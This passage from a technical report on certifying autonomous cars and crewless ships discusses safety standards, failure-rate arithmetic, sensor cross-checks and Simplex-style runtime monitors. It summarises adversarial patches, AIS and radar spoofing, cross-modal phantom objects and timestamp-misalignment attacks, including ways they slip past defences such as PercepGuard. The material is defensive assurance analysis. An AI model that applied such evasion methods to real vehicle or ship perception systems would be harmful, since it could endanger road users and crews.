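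The cybersecurity standard may come closer to setting a threshold. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes a draft that would let a company specify how feasible an attack should still be once protections are in place. The drafters expected to put this in an informative annex, so it would be optional even for companies that follow the document.

Other standards cover the robustness of neural networks in general. Of the 886 standards the GuardAI research project collected, its *D5.4 Review of EU and international standards* (2026) identifies two, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, as directly applicable to assessing robustness. The second covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of sample tests. Typically, a program tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same for every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than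 ε. Such a proof is stronger than any number of tests, but it applies to only one original image, and someone has to choose ε. A sticker changes a small group of pixels by a large amount, so a proof for small changes across the whole image doesn't cover it.

A rough calculation shows how a manufacturer could derive its own threshold. The EU's example of an acceptance criterion is one death per ten million hours. Suppose a robotaxi meets ten stop signs an hour, and one misreading in 100 kills somebody. Even if misread stop signs caused all the permitted deaths, the limit would be:

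10⁻⁷ / (10 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁶

The robotaxi could misread one stop sign in a million. If one sign in 1,000 has a sticker and the detector misreads only stickered signs, it could misread one in 1,000 of them. These assumptions are invented, but a company could replace most of them with measurements.

The last step fails if there is an attacker, because an average failure rate no longer applies. If every passing car misreads the attacker's sign, the same assumptions give one death for every 100 cars. A useful threshold for attacks would have to specify what the attacker can do, such as how large a sticker they can use and how many designs they can try, and then require the car to stop in nearly every attempt.

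The scope of the draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, includes measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. The standard covers high-risk AI systems in general and calls for these measures "where appropriate", so a company could still argue about which ones it needs.

### Gaps between the standards

Werling and colleagues argue that the existing standards are not enough to validate a car at level 3 or above. They found overlaps between the standards that create redundant work, and gaps where nobody may be responsible.

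At lower levels of automation, the driver fills many of these gaps. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system with a simple limit on how hard it can steer. The limit prevents swerves too sudden for the driver to correct, and the driver can handle slower drifting. The manufacturer might then accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, it can demonstrate that rate with about 3,000 hours of failure-free driving. Without an attentive driver, the perception system has to be far more reliable than road tests can practically demonstrate.

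ISO 21448 suggests dividing a safety target for the whole car into targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already done it. Werling and colleagues see this as the most serious gap, and they propose measuring components separately and combining the results. In one example, a camera, a lidar and a radar are each tested on 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two respectively. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect a pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to react about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, roughly 100 times as much data.

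The benefit of sensor voting depends entirely on the sensors failing independently, and fog or an attacker could make them fail together. Voting also helps less with recognizing stop signs, because radar can't read signs and lidar reads them poorly, so no equivalent sensor can check the camera's result.

Abbaspour and colleagues criticise the treatment of components with a QM rating. In their example, a car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway. The perception module wrongly places it on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. They rate the danger S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, which is only QM under ISO 26262. Companies often exclude such components from further safety analysis. Yet ISO 21448 calls for a closer look at the remaining risk here, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

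They are right that a QM rating does not make an AI component harmless. But a company that applied ISO 21448 properly would have found the hazard in their example, so the example is better evidence that companies misuse the standards than that there is a gap between them.

The usual reply to these criticisms is that each standard covers only part of the problem and that companies should use them together. ISO describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as complementary, and ISO/PAS 8800 as a tailoring or extension of both. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) likewise presents ISO/PAS 8800 as filling a gap in the two older standards' coverage of AI. On this view, the limited coverage of detection rates in ISO 26262 is not a flaw.

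This reply works fairly well for learned behaviour. There is a clear route from ISO 21448 to ISO/PAS 8800 for stickers that end up on signs by chance, and the battery study shows how an independent assessor could follow such a route. But Werling and colleagues' objection remains, because even together the standards don't give a company a method for calculating a component's target.

The reply is weaker for deception because the AI specification is only loosely connected to the cybersecurity standard. ISO/TS 5083 could help. In slides about the draft, Simkin (2021) said it would outline cybersecurity considerations at every step of developing an automated car. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. It could therefore bring the safety, security and AI teams together, if the company gives one of them the job of testing altered signs.

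Pavlitska and colleagues propose a more direct solution. The safety and security teams would start from the same description of the perception system, analyze it in parallel and compare the resulting goals. The company would then examine the sticker as both a hazard and an attack, whatever its maker intended. The method does not need a new standard, so a manufacturer could adopt it now.

### When a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

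Contracts are the most direct way to enforce ISO 26262. A carmaker can refuse to buy a part unless the supplier shows that it meets the standard, and suppliers pay for certificates to win such business. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) cites a processor from Andes Technology that the certification company SGS-TÜV Saar certified to ASIL D in 2025. Such a certificate covers faults in the processor but doesn't show that a neural network running on it can read a stop sign, so a buyer who wants evidence of that has to ask for it separately.

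Liability gives manufacturers another reason to follow the standards. After an accident, a court can treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done, even if the law didn't require manufacturers to follow it. If a robotaxi hit someone after misreading an altered sign, the injured person's lawyers could ask why the company had ignored a weakness named in UL 4600. Following the standards would help the company's defence, but the company would still have to justify the failure rate it had chosen.

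Approval authorities can also expect a manufacturer to use recognised methods. Werling and colleagues say that their framework, which BMW designed to meet and supplement the existing standards, was the basis for the regulatory approval of its level 3 system. The UN cybersecurity regulation, R155, was adopted in June 2020 according to NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, before ISO/SAE 21434 came out in August 2021. A manufacturer can use the standard to organise its evidence for R155, but the authority judges the car against the regulation. Contracts and liability matter more in the United States, which has no such approval.

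ISO/SAE 21434 applies only to systems whose development or modification began after its publication, so an older camera module could remain outside the standard until someone modifies the module. ISO/PAS 8800 has had less time to enter contracts and approval practice, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026. A carmaker that cites ISO/PAS 8800 in a contract would be wise to state the edition and add its own pass mark for altered road signs.

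## Checking sensors against each other to detect deception

Software on a crewless ship can check an unexpected AIS contact against radar and cameras, much as an officer would. Comparing sensors in this way can detect both false AIS messages and adversarial patches, whereas most defences for a single detector deal with only one type of attack.

A vehicle can carry several sensors without checking them against each other. Many vehicles use sensor fusion, which merges the readings into one best estimate, and that estimate may depend mostly on one sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five published camera-radar models on recorded driving data. Heavily blurring the camera images cut one model's detection score by 25 percent, even though its radar data were intact. Deleting 70 percent of the radar points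 cut the score by only 3 percent. This suggests that the model hardly uses its radar and so has little to fall back on when someone deceives the camera. Zhou and colleagues recommend adding explicit checks that the sensors agree.

### How the Plymouth system scores a contact

The University of Plymouth team that attacked Bauza's detector has since built a defence that checks sensors against each other. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) describes this defence, Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), which helps a remote operator judge which objects detected around the vessel are real.

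The system first combines the radar display, the AIS display and the camera view in a single image. Three versions of YOLOv8, a widely used object detection network, then search the image, each trained for one of the inputs. For every contact, a network returns a class such as "ship", a box around the object and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system then runs three checks.

The multisensor check looks for a matching contact from another sensor. The position check then tests whether the matching contacts are in the same place. This takes some geometry, because radar and AIS show the sea from above while the camera looks across it. The system converts positions with a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix H that maps points on one flat surface to points on another:

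p′ = Hp

Here p = (x, y, 1) is a point on the radar display and p′ is the corresponding point in the camera image, scaled so that its last number is also 1. The method suits the sea because the sea is nearly flat, but the result is never exact. The system therefore centres a bell curve on each contact and treats a match as less probable the farther it is from that centre.

The metadata check compares the length and width in a ship's AIS messages with the size of its radar echo, which should be large for a tanker. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, classifies the pair as plausible or implausible. Because this part of the defence is itself learned, an assessor would also need to see its training data and test results.

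The system then adjusts the detector's confidence:

C = min(max(C₀ + s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + s₃δ₃, 0), 1)

C₀ is the original confidence. For each check, s is +1 if the contact passes and −1 if it fails, and δ is a fixed amount that the developer chooses. The min and max keep the result between 0 and 1. The operator sees the new score, and the system does not delete contacts that score badly.

### A false tanker and a real boat

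The table works through three contacts with invented starting values. Each check is assumed to be worth 0.3, a figure Walter and colleagues use as an example.

| | False tanker, on AIS only | Real small boat, on camera only | False tanker at the position of a buoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Multisensor check | Fail, −0.3 | Fail, −0.3 | Pass, +0.3 |
| Position check | Fail, −0.3 | Fail, −0.3 | Pass, +0.3 |
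| Metadata check | Fail, −0.3 | Fail, −0.3 | Fail, −0.3 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Final confidence | 0 | 0 | 1.0 or 0.7 |

The first column shows the attack on the crewless cargo ship described earlier, where the checks work as intended. The second shows a wooden fishing boat that carries no AIS and gives a weak radar return. The fishing boat gets the same score as the false tanker, although it is real and the ship could hit it.

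Walter and colleagues apply the multisensor check "when appropriate", so a developer could exempt boats that are too small to expect on radar. But their formula doesn't give a value of s for when the check doesn't apply. Setting s to 0 would leave the boat at 0.7. It would also help an attacker whose false contact looks like a small boat, so the developer has to give up some protection against deception to keep real boats safe. The same problem arises with cars. *Seeing is Deceiving* warns that a naive check could discard a real obstacle that lidar detects but the camera misses in the dark.

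In the third column, the attacker sends AIS messages for a tanker at the position of a buoy, which gives a real radar echo. Walter and colleagues added the metadata check to catch this trick, but their paper has two versions of the calculation, which give different results here. The equation adds everything up and clamps once at the end, so 1.2 becomes 1.0. The pseudocode clamps after every check, so the score goes from 0.9 to 1.0, stays at 1.0 and then drops to 0.7. The order of the checks also matters in the pseudocode. If the failed check came first, the score would go to 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.0.

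The equation therefore gives the false tanker full confidence, and the pseudocode leaves it far above the 0.3 that the detectors need to report a contact. A developer could give the metadata check more weight, but in the equation that weight would have to exceed 1.2 to bring this tanker below 0.3. Any contact that passed such a check would score at least 0.9, even if it failed both other checks. It would be simpler to raise an alarm for any implausible size, whatever the contact's score.

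### Four experiments with data from Bauza

Walter and colleagues recorded Bauza's camera, radar, AIS and chart displays on several days between 2022 and 2024, in a test area off Plymouth, and labelled the recordings by hand. They also demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but their measurements come from sets of stored scenes. The baseline is the same detectors without the checks. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one), so lower is better.

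| Experiment | Scenes | Baseline | DFCR | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300 | 0.171 | 0.121 | None tested |
| Pixel changes | 100 | 0.499 | 0.323 | JPEG compression 0.195, added noise 0.499 |
| Patch for the camera | Not stated | 0.254 | 0 | Adversarial training 0.199 |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 100 | 0.513 | 0 | None tested |
| Three false signals | 100 | 0.645 | 0.514 | None tested |
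| Five false signals | 100 | 0.622 | 0.444 | None tested |

Without an attack, the checks improved the scores on average because real contacts often confirmed each other. But the gap between the smallest and largest error grew from 0.62 to 0.77. Since no error can be below zero, at least one was 0.77 or more, so a genuine contact ended up with a confidence of 0.23 or less. That is below the 0.3 needed for a detection, so the problem of the real small boat is probably not just hypothetical.

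In the second experiment, an evolutionary algorithm tried many changes to the image and kept those that made the radar and AIS detectors report objects that did not exist. DFCR reduced the squared error by 35 percent, but JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, reduced it by 61 percent. Even with DFCR, the false contacts had an average confidence of 0.54.

Walter and colleagues object that compression gave less consistent results, can erase distant boats and fails against images designed to survive it. These are good reasons not to rely on compression alone, but a developer could use both methods. DFCR still did worse against this attack, probably because all three detectors search the same combined image. An attacker who can alter that image can create a radar contact and an AIS contact that support each other, without touching either sensor.

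The patches in the third experiment made the camera detector report objects that were not there. Adversarial training with 197 extra patches helped only a little, while DFCR cut the confidence in these objects to zero every time. The scoring makes this result less surprising, because an object that appears only on camera can fail all three checks. A real boat that only the camera can see could fail them too, and Walter and colleagues do not report results for such boats separately.

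The experiment also did not test patches that hide a vessel. If a patch hides a real ship from the camera, the ship's radar contact no longer has a matching camera detection. The checks could then lower the system's confidence in the radar, the one sensor that is right.

DFCR also eliminated the error when there was one false AIS or radar signal. With three, it reduced the error by only 20 percent, and with five by 29 percent. Walter and colleagues suggest that more false contacts give the checks more information, which would explain the improvement from three to five but not the much better result with one. A likelier explanation is that a false AIS signal sometimes landed near a false radar signal and seemed to confirm it.

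The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 35 percent for perturbation attacks and up to 100 percent for patches and spoofing. The 100 percent for spoofing applies only to a single false signal. The 35 percent is calculated from squared errors, but the plain average error in that experiment fell by 23 percent.

The checks also increased the average time to process a scene from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, using code that the team had not optimised. The delay matters little on most ships, but a car on a motorway would travel about five metres further before reacting.

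### Comparing a vessel's appearance with its motion

DFCR mainly tests whether sensors agree that an object exists. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies a case in which the sensors agree but the defender still misjudges the threat. In the Red Sea, attackers have disguised explosive uncrewed craft as fishing boats. A port's camera and radar would both detect such a boat, but the camera would label it harmless.

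Reifschneider first used digital images to test printed hull patches against the camera detectors. The patches hid the hostile boat in 5 to 29 percent of attempts, and they worked less often when the attacker knew less about the detector. An alarm that sounds whenever radar tracks an object the camera doesn't detect would catch those cases. None of the 420 attempts made a detector label the boat as harmless, but a physical disguise can cause that error without an attack on the software.

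The proposed defence compares the camera's label for a boat with the motion that radar measures. One check raises an alarm if the boat is too fast for its apparent class. The other raises an alarm if the closing rate, which is how quickly the distance to the protected site shrinks, is too high for that class. For a boat that looks like a pleasure craft, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. Reifschneider set them using only harmless traffic, aiming for false alarms in 5 percent of encounters.

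No public recordings of attacks exist, so Reifschneider took recorded approaches by harmless vessels and replaced the last part of each with a simulated run towards the site. The table shows how often each check detected boats labelled as pleasure craft that began a direct run within four nautical miles.

| Speed of the run | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| 30.3 knots | 96% | 99% |
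| 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| 10 knots | 11% | 27% |

The two checks complement each other. A boat that heads off to one side closes on the site more slowly than it travels, so it can avoid the closing-rate alarm, but the speed check will catch it if it is fast. An attacker who knows both limits can stay below them. The two checks together caught only 27 percent of the boats in one set of moderate-speed, off-axis approaches. However, staying under the closing-rate limit from six nautical miles out takes at least 31 minutes, compared with about 11 for a direct run at 30 knots. That gives the defender more time to notice the boat by other means, although a late turn towards the site can cut the alarm's warning to under a minute.

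False alarms are the main drawback. At least one of the checks flagged 4.9 percent of 757 harmless encounters, and 12.3 percent of the 253 that involved pleasure craft. At that rate, a marina entrance with 100 harmless pleasure-craft encounters a day would produce about 12 false alarms daily, and operators might soon start to ignore the alarms.

The camera's label contributed less than the study's title suggests. With a single closing-rate limit for all vessel types, the check still detected 91 percent of the runs at 15 knots and 90 percent at 20 knots, so most detections needed only the motion measured by radar. Reifschneider also tried statistical models that learned normal motion from data, and the best detected about 80 percent of the same runs. The fixed limit's better performance is encouraging for certification, since an assessor can read and test a fixed limit much more easily than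 a learned model.

These results come from recorded tracks and simulated boats, not field tests. AIS tracks from one week of US traffic stood in for radar, so the data had no radar noise and left out boats without AIS. Reifschneider assumed that the system always matched the right radar track to the right camera image, and that the disguise always worked. The simulated boats changed speed instantly. A ship would need different limits from a port, because two harmless ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each close at 30 knots.

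### Similar checks for cars

Reifschneider adapted the idea from PercepGuard, a defence for cars described in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. PercepGuard compares an object's label with how the object moves. If an attack makes the detector label a car as a pedestrian, the object will still move like a car. In tests that included attackers who knew about the defence, PercepGuard detected 99 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which would be too high if every alarm made the car brake.

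PercepGuard measures motion by tracking the object's bounding box in the camera image, so an attack on the camera can affect both sides of the comparison. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on camera-based tracking systems, reports an attack that got past PercepGuard at every alarm threshold tried. Radar is a better reference because a patch or a coat of paint doesn't change the speed radar measures.

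*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks a car's other sensors against its camera. It picks out fixed points in earlier camera frames, such as the corners of buildings, and calculates their 3D positions. It then predicts where those points should appear in the next frame if the car has moved as its sensors report. If false satellite signals indicate that the car has drifted sideways, the predicted positions won't match those in the actual frame. The check takes less than a tenth of a second on an ordinary processor. Xu and colleagues report that it detected all the spoofing attacks they tried in simulation, and they also tested it on a real vehicle.

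In their review of attacks on cars, Khan and colleagues identify a lack of defences that check whether sensors agree. PhyScout is at least a partial exception, but few of the 48 studies in the review attack combined sensors, so researchers have tested such defences much less thoroughly than they have tested cameras.

### Why two error rates can't simply be multiplied

Developers can do much less testing if they assess sensors separately and combine the results, as Werling and colleagues propose. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the same argument for a target of fewer than one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. Testing the combined system directly against that target would take as much data as 3.3 million cars would record in a year. Both proposals depend on the sensors' errors being roughly independent.

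Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss one boat in 1,000 and that the ship reacts if either detects it. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same boat once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Directly demonstrating a joint miss rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a joint miss, by the 3/n rule. Demonstrating a miss rate of one in 1,000 for each sensor takes about 3,700 error-free trials per sensor, slightly more than the 3,000 the rule gives, because both results have to hold at once.

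Now suppose that the sea is rough 1 percent of the time. Spray covers the lens and waves clutter the radar, so each sensor misses one boat in ten. In calm water, each misses one in 10,000. The average is still about one miss in 1,000 for each sensor. But in rough water both sensors miss the same boat once in 100, which works out to about once in 10,000 over all conditions. That is roughly 80 times as often as multiplying the two averages would give.

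If two sensors have the same error rate p, the general formula is:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two sensors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the sensors always fail together. If each sensor fails once in 1,000 cases (p = 0.001), a correlation of 0.001 doubles how often both fail. At a correlation of 0.6, both fail about once in 1,700 cases, 600 times as often as with independent errors.

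Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of neural networks to recognise small images. Even in the most dissimilar pairs, which differed in design and training data, the networks' errors had a correlation close to 0.6. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks simulated views from different sensors reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data.

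Those were simple image-recognition tasks, so 0.6 is not an estimate for a ship's camera and radar, which should have less in common. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* goes further and states that some pairs of sensors have uncorrelated errors. An assessor shouldn't accept that without measurements, because even a tiny correlation matters when error rates are low. The developer has to run both sensors on the same scenes and count how often they fail together.

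The assumption that checks err independently can be far off. In Reifschneider's 757 encounters, the speed check raised 21 false alarms and the closing-rate check about 32. If these had been independent, about one encounter would have triggered both, but 16 did. This overlap kept the total number of false alarms down, but the same overlap in missed detections would be dangerous.

The decision rule matters as much as the correlation. If a ship reacts when either sensor detects a boat, it misses a boat only when both sensors do, which is rare, but an attacker can make it turn by deceiving one sensor. If it reacts only when both sensors agree, an attacker has to create two matching false signals to make it turn, but can hide a real boat by deceiving one sensor. Under this second rule, the ship in the example would also miss about one boat in 500 even without an attack. DFCR's penalties push the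 ship towards the second rule.

### Deceiving several sensors at once

These calculations don't apply to an attacker who deliberately makes the sensors fail together. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated a false pedestrian or vehicle that appeared at the same place in the camera image and the lidar data. The perception system accepted it in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5 percent). They did not build the attack equipment, which would have to keep both signals aligned on a moving car. They also don't report how often a false lidar object alone would have succeeded, so the result doesn't show how much coordinating the two signals helped.

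At sea, the value of checking AIS messages against radar depends largely on how hard it is to fake a radar echo. Walter and colleagues assume that it is very difficult, particularly if the echo has to match the size of a tanker. This is reasonable if the attacker has only an AIS transmitter. It is less safe for a naval vessel, whose opponents may have equipment for deceiving radar. A false AIS message for a small workboat would also need only a small echo to support it.

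Different sensors can also depend on the same clock. Before a car combines a camera image with a lidar scan, it matches them by their timestamps. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) changed the timestamps so that the car paired a current image with an old scan, both of them genuine. Delaying the lidar data by one frame reduced the score for detecting cars by up to 88.5 percent. In a full driving simulation, the attack caused collisions and made the car brake for objects that weren't there.

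To pass off an old scan as current, an attacker first has to get into the vehicle's internal network or one of its sensor controllers, so conventional cybersecurity offers some protection. But Shahriar and colleagues point out that neither PercepGuard nor PhyScout verifies the recorded times. An old scan shows real objects moving in plausible ways, so both systems may fail to flag it.

Cars that exchange radio messages can receive false ones, much as ships can over AIS. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a check that compares these messages with the car's own sensor data, but notes that it fails if an attacker can manipulate both. The paper suggests using either hardware that proves a sensor's data are unaltered or sensors that an attacker would have to deceive in different ways. The hardware would help against changed timestamps but not against a laser or an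 adversarial patch, because these change what the sensor captures, and the hardware would still certify the resulting data as unaltered.

An assessor can still test the sensor checks directly. For a ship, the trial could start with false AIS messages reporting a tanker in empty water, then repeat them with a radar reflector at the reported position. The trial should also include a real boat that only one sensor can detect, because a system could pass both spoofing tests by distrusting everything it can't confirm.

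## Independent monitors and safe fallback

When a sensor check fails, another part of the ship or car must determine what happens next. In one widely studied design, this is a small, conventional program that an assessor can examine line by line. The learned system stays in control as long as its commands pass the program's safety check, and a simple backup takes over if they fail.

### The Simplex design

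Engineers call this design Simplex. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented it as a way for factories to install new control software while production continued. The part they didn't trust was an upgrade that might contain bugs, not a neural network. Today the design usually has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which does the job well but which nobody can fully verify
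- a safe controller, which does something much simpler, such as stopping
- a runtime monitor, which watches the system and switches between the two controllers.

Sha and colleagues sort a machine's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. For a car on a cliff road, driving in the lane is operational, being on the verge is hazardous, and going over the edge is a mishap. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while there is still room for it to stop the car.

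The usual alternative was to run copies of one program on several computers and go with the majority. This protects against a broken computer but not against a design mistake, because every copy contains it. Writing several different programs costs money, and the University of Illinois has a formula for what that does to reliability in *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, lecture slides based on Sha's:

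R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the chance that a program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. The table applies the formula to a program that fails once in ten years on average, with the same total budget in each row.

| What the developer builds | Chance of failure within a year |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 9.5% |
| Three different complex programs with a majority vote | 16.7% |
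| One complex program and a backup a tenth as complex, with half the budget each | 0.4% |

The formula is a simplifying assumption rather than a measured result. The last row also assumes that the two programs fail independently, that the switch always works, and that a car stopped safely by its backup counts as a success. Still, the formula helps explain why, in Sha's approach, money goes to a simple backup rather than a second complex system.

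In road vehicles, the pattern is often called doer/checker. Salako and Muhammad describe a version in which a learned doer proposes commands and a checker evaluates those commands and some of the steps that led to them. A selector then approves the command, rejects it or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state for when it can't continue safely.

The checker's value depends on how separate it is from the doer. *SafeDSE* (2026) compares several arrangements. A checker on the same processor as the doer can catch an implausible output. If the checker runs on another processor, a hardware fault in the doer's processor no longer disables it, and building it differently keeps it from repeating the doer's design mistakes. These arrangements do little to catch an output that is plausible but wrong, such as a report of an empty road when a pedestrian is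 standing there. To catch that kind of error, the checker needs its own information about the road.

### Verified obstacle detection

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, get this information from lidar. They reduce the question to whether an obstacle exists, because a car doesn't have to know what an object is to avoid hitting it. Their monitor uses a conventional algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground by geometry. For a given lidar, they calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to be certain to detect it, and they draw a straight line above the results:

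y ≥ ax + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. No one can currently derive a comparable line for a large neural network.

They also tried the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possibly missed. The team inspected these by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the algorithm had split in two, and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. By the 3/n rule, that would put the miss rate below about one in 2,500, but the evidence is weaker than this because the count includes the same vehicle in consecutive images. The geometric analysis covers only the step that separates obstacles from ground, not the later steps that filter noise and draw boundaries around objects.

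The monitor brakes if the lidar algorithm detects an obstacle that the learned system has missed and the car could hit that obstacle before it has time to stop. But if the learned system has detected the obstacle, the monitor leaves the decision to that system, even if the car is about to crash. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting a deer, for example, may be better than crashing into another vehicle.

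The reason is fair, but Perception Simplex leaves the planner unsupervised. An assessor can find gaps like this by assuming that the learned system does the worst thing it can, with full knowledge of the monitor's design. Here, it could report every obstacle correctly and still drive into one. The Waymo car that detected a flood and drove into it did something similar. Perception Simplex therefore reduces the evidence needed for the learned detector, but not for the planner.

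### The last safe moment to brake

A monitor that brakes for every distant object would make the car useless, so it should wait until braking is the only safe option left. The distance at which it must act is:

d = vL + v²/(2a) + m

Here v is the speed, L is the delay before the brakes take hold, a is the deceleration and m is a safety margin. The car is safe only if the monitor can detect the obstacle from at least that far away.

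Bansal and colleagues calculate a maximum safe speed of 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h) for their simulated car. This speed implies that the monitor is certain to detect the back of a saloon car only from about 21.2 metres, although the lidar's range is 100 metres. Their assumed delay of 0.01 seconds is too short, because the monitor's calculations alone took up to 0.048 seconds in their own timings, excluding the wait for the next lidar scan.

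Suppose instead that the delay is 0.3 seconds, including the scan and the build-up of brake pressure, and that the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary car. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a margin of one metre, the monitor must act at 20.5 metres:

(15 × 0.3) + 15² / (2 × 7.5) + 1 = 20.5

Since detection is certain at 21.2 metres, the monitor has about 0.05 seconds to spare. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², it would have to act at 33.6 metres, where detection is not yet certain. If it braked at 21.2 metres, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 34 km/h. The car's safe speed in the wet is at most about 42 km/h, so the monitor must also limit the speed and have information about how slippery the road is.

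### The same decision on a large ship

Ships brake far more weakly than cars. The IMO's manoeuvrability standards allow a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop with its engines in reverse, and up to 20 times for some very heavy ships. A 300-metre container ship that just meets the usual limit would take 4.5 kilometres to stop. From 18 knots, that would take about 16 minutes, with an average deceleration nearly 800 times weaker than the car's.

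Suppose that the monitor needs 30 seconds of radar data to confirm a small boat, and that the ship should stop at least 500 metres from it. The detection ranges in the table are also assumptions.

| | Car, dry road | Car, wet road | Ship, calm sea | Ship, rough sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the delay | 4.5 m | 4.5 m | 278 m | 278 m |
| Stopping distance | 15 m | 28.1 m | 4,500 m | 4,500 m |
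| Safety margin | 1 m | 1 m | 500 m | 500 m |
| Monitor must act at | 20.5 m | 33.6 m | 5,278 m | 5,278 m |
| Reliable detection from | 21.2 m | 21.2 m | 6,000 m | 3,000 m |
| Time to spare | 0.05 s | None | 78 s | None |

In the rough sea, the ship would have to slow to roughly 13 knots to be able to stop in time. Even in the calm sea, the calculation assumes that the boat stays where it is. A boat approaching at 10 knots would cover about five kilometres while the ship was stopping.

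Turning is usually the better choice. Under the same standards, the ship should travel no more than 4.5 lengths forward, or 1,350 metres, while turning through 90 degrees. Allowing for the delay and the margin, the monitor could wait until the boat was about 2.1 kilometres away. But a safe turn requires deep enough water, no other ship in the way and a direction that fits the collision regulations. A monitor that checks all this is no longer a small program, and the charts and traffic data it needs can be wrong. The car's monitor is easy to certify largely because braking is such a simple fallback.

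### Where to stop

A car that brakes in time but stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle itself. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and the choice of stopping place affect safety after a fault. A car that has lost one camera might reach the hard shoulder, while one that has lost most of its sensors may have to stop in its lane.

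A vehicle can prepare for a fault by having a safe stop ready at all times. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes planners that verify, as the car drives, that a path to a safe state still exists. But the stop must still be possible after the fault. A path to the shoulder is of little use if the only sensor covering the next lane has failed, so the fallback may need its own sensors, computer and power supply.

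A ship may have no safe place to stop comparable to a road's hard shoulder. It drifts when its engines are off, and it can anchor only where the water is shallow enough. If it stopped in a busy strait, other ships would have to avoid it. Out at sea, it may be safer to keep moving slowly into the wind, which requires working engines and steering. The MASS Code calls for planned safe states, but the right state changes along the route, so an assessor should look at a plan for each part of the voyage.

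Designers must also decide when the learned system gets control back. In traditional Simplex, the backup keeps control permanently, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), which presents a way to switch back. A ship drifting towards a coast can't wait long for a technician, as a parked car can.

### What certification gains

Independent monitors and fallbacks appeal to certifiers because most of the strict evidence can concern the conventional parts of the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as a way to certify advanced controllers that cannot meet current standards, by rigorously verifying the monitor, the backup and the switching logic instead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make it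 fully verifiable. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats the monitor as part of a small trusted base for the whole car.

A rough calculation shows how much testing this could avoid. Suppose the target is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, and the learned system gives one dangerous command in 1,000 hours. The monitor and fallback must then handle all but one in 10,000 of those commands. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 3,000 hours without a dangerous command from the learned system, and about 30,000 dangerous commands that the monitor handles without a miss. They can stage most of these commands in simulation. Testing the whole car directly would take 30 million hours. Requirements, traceability and code coverage also become useful again for the monitor, because it is ordinary software.

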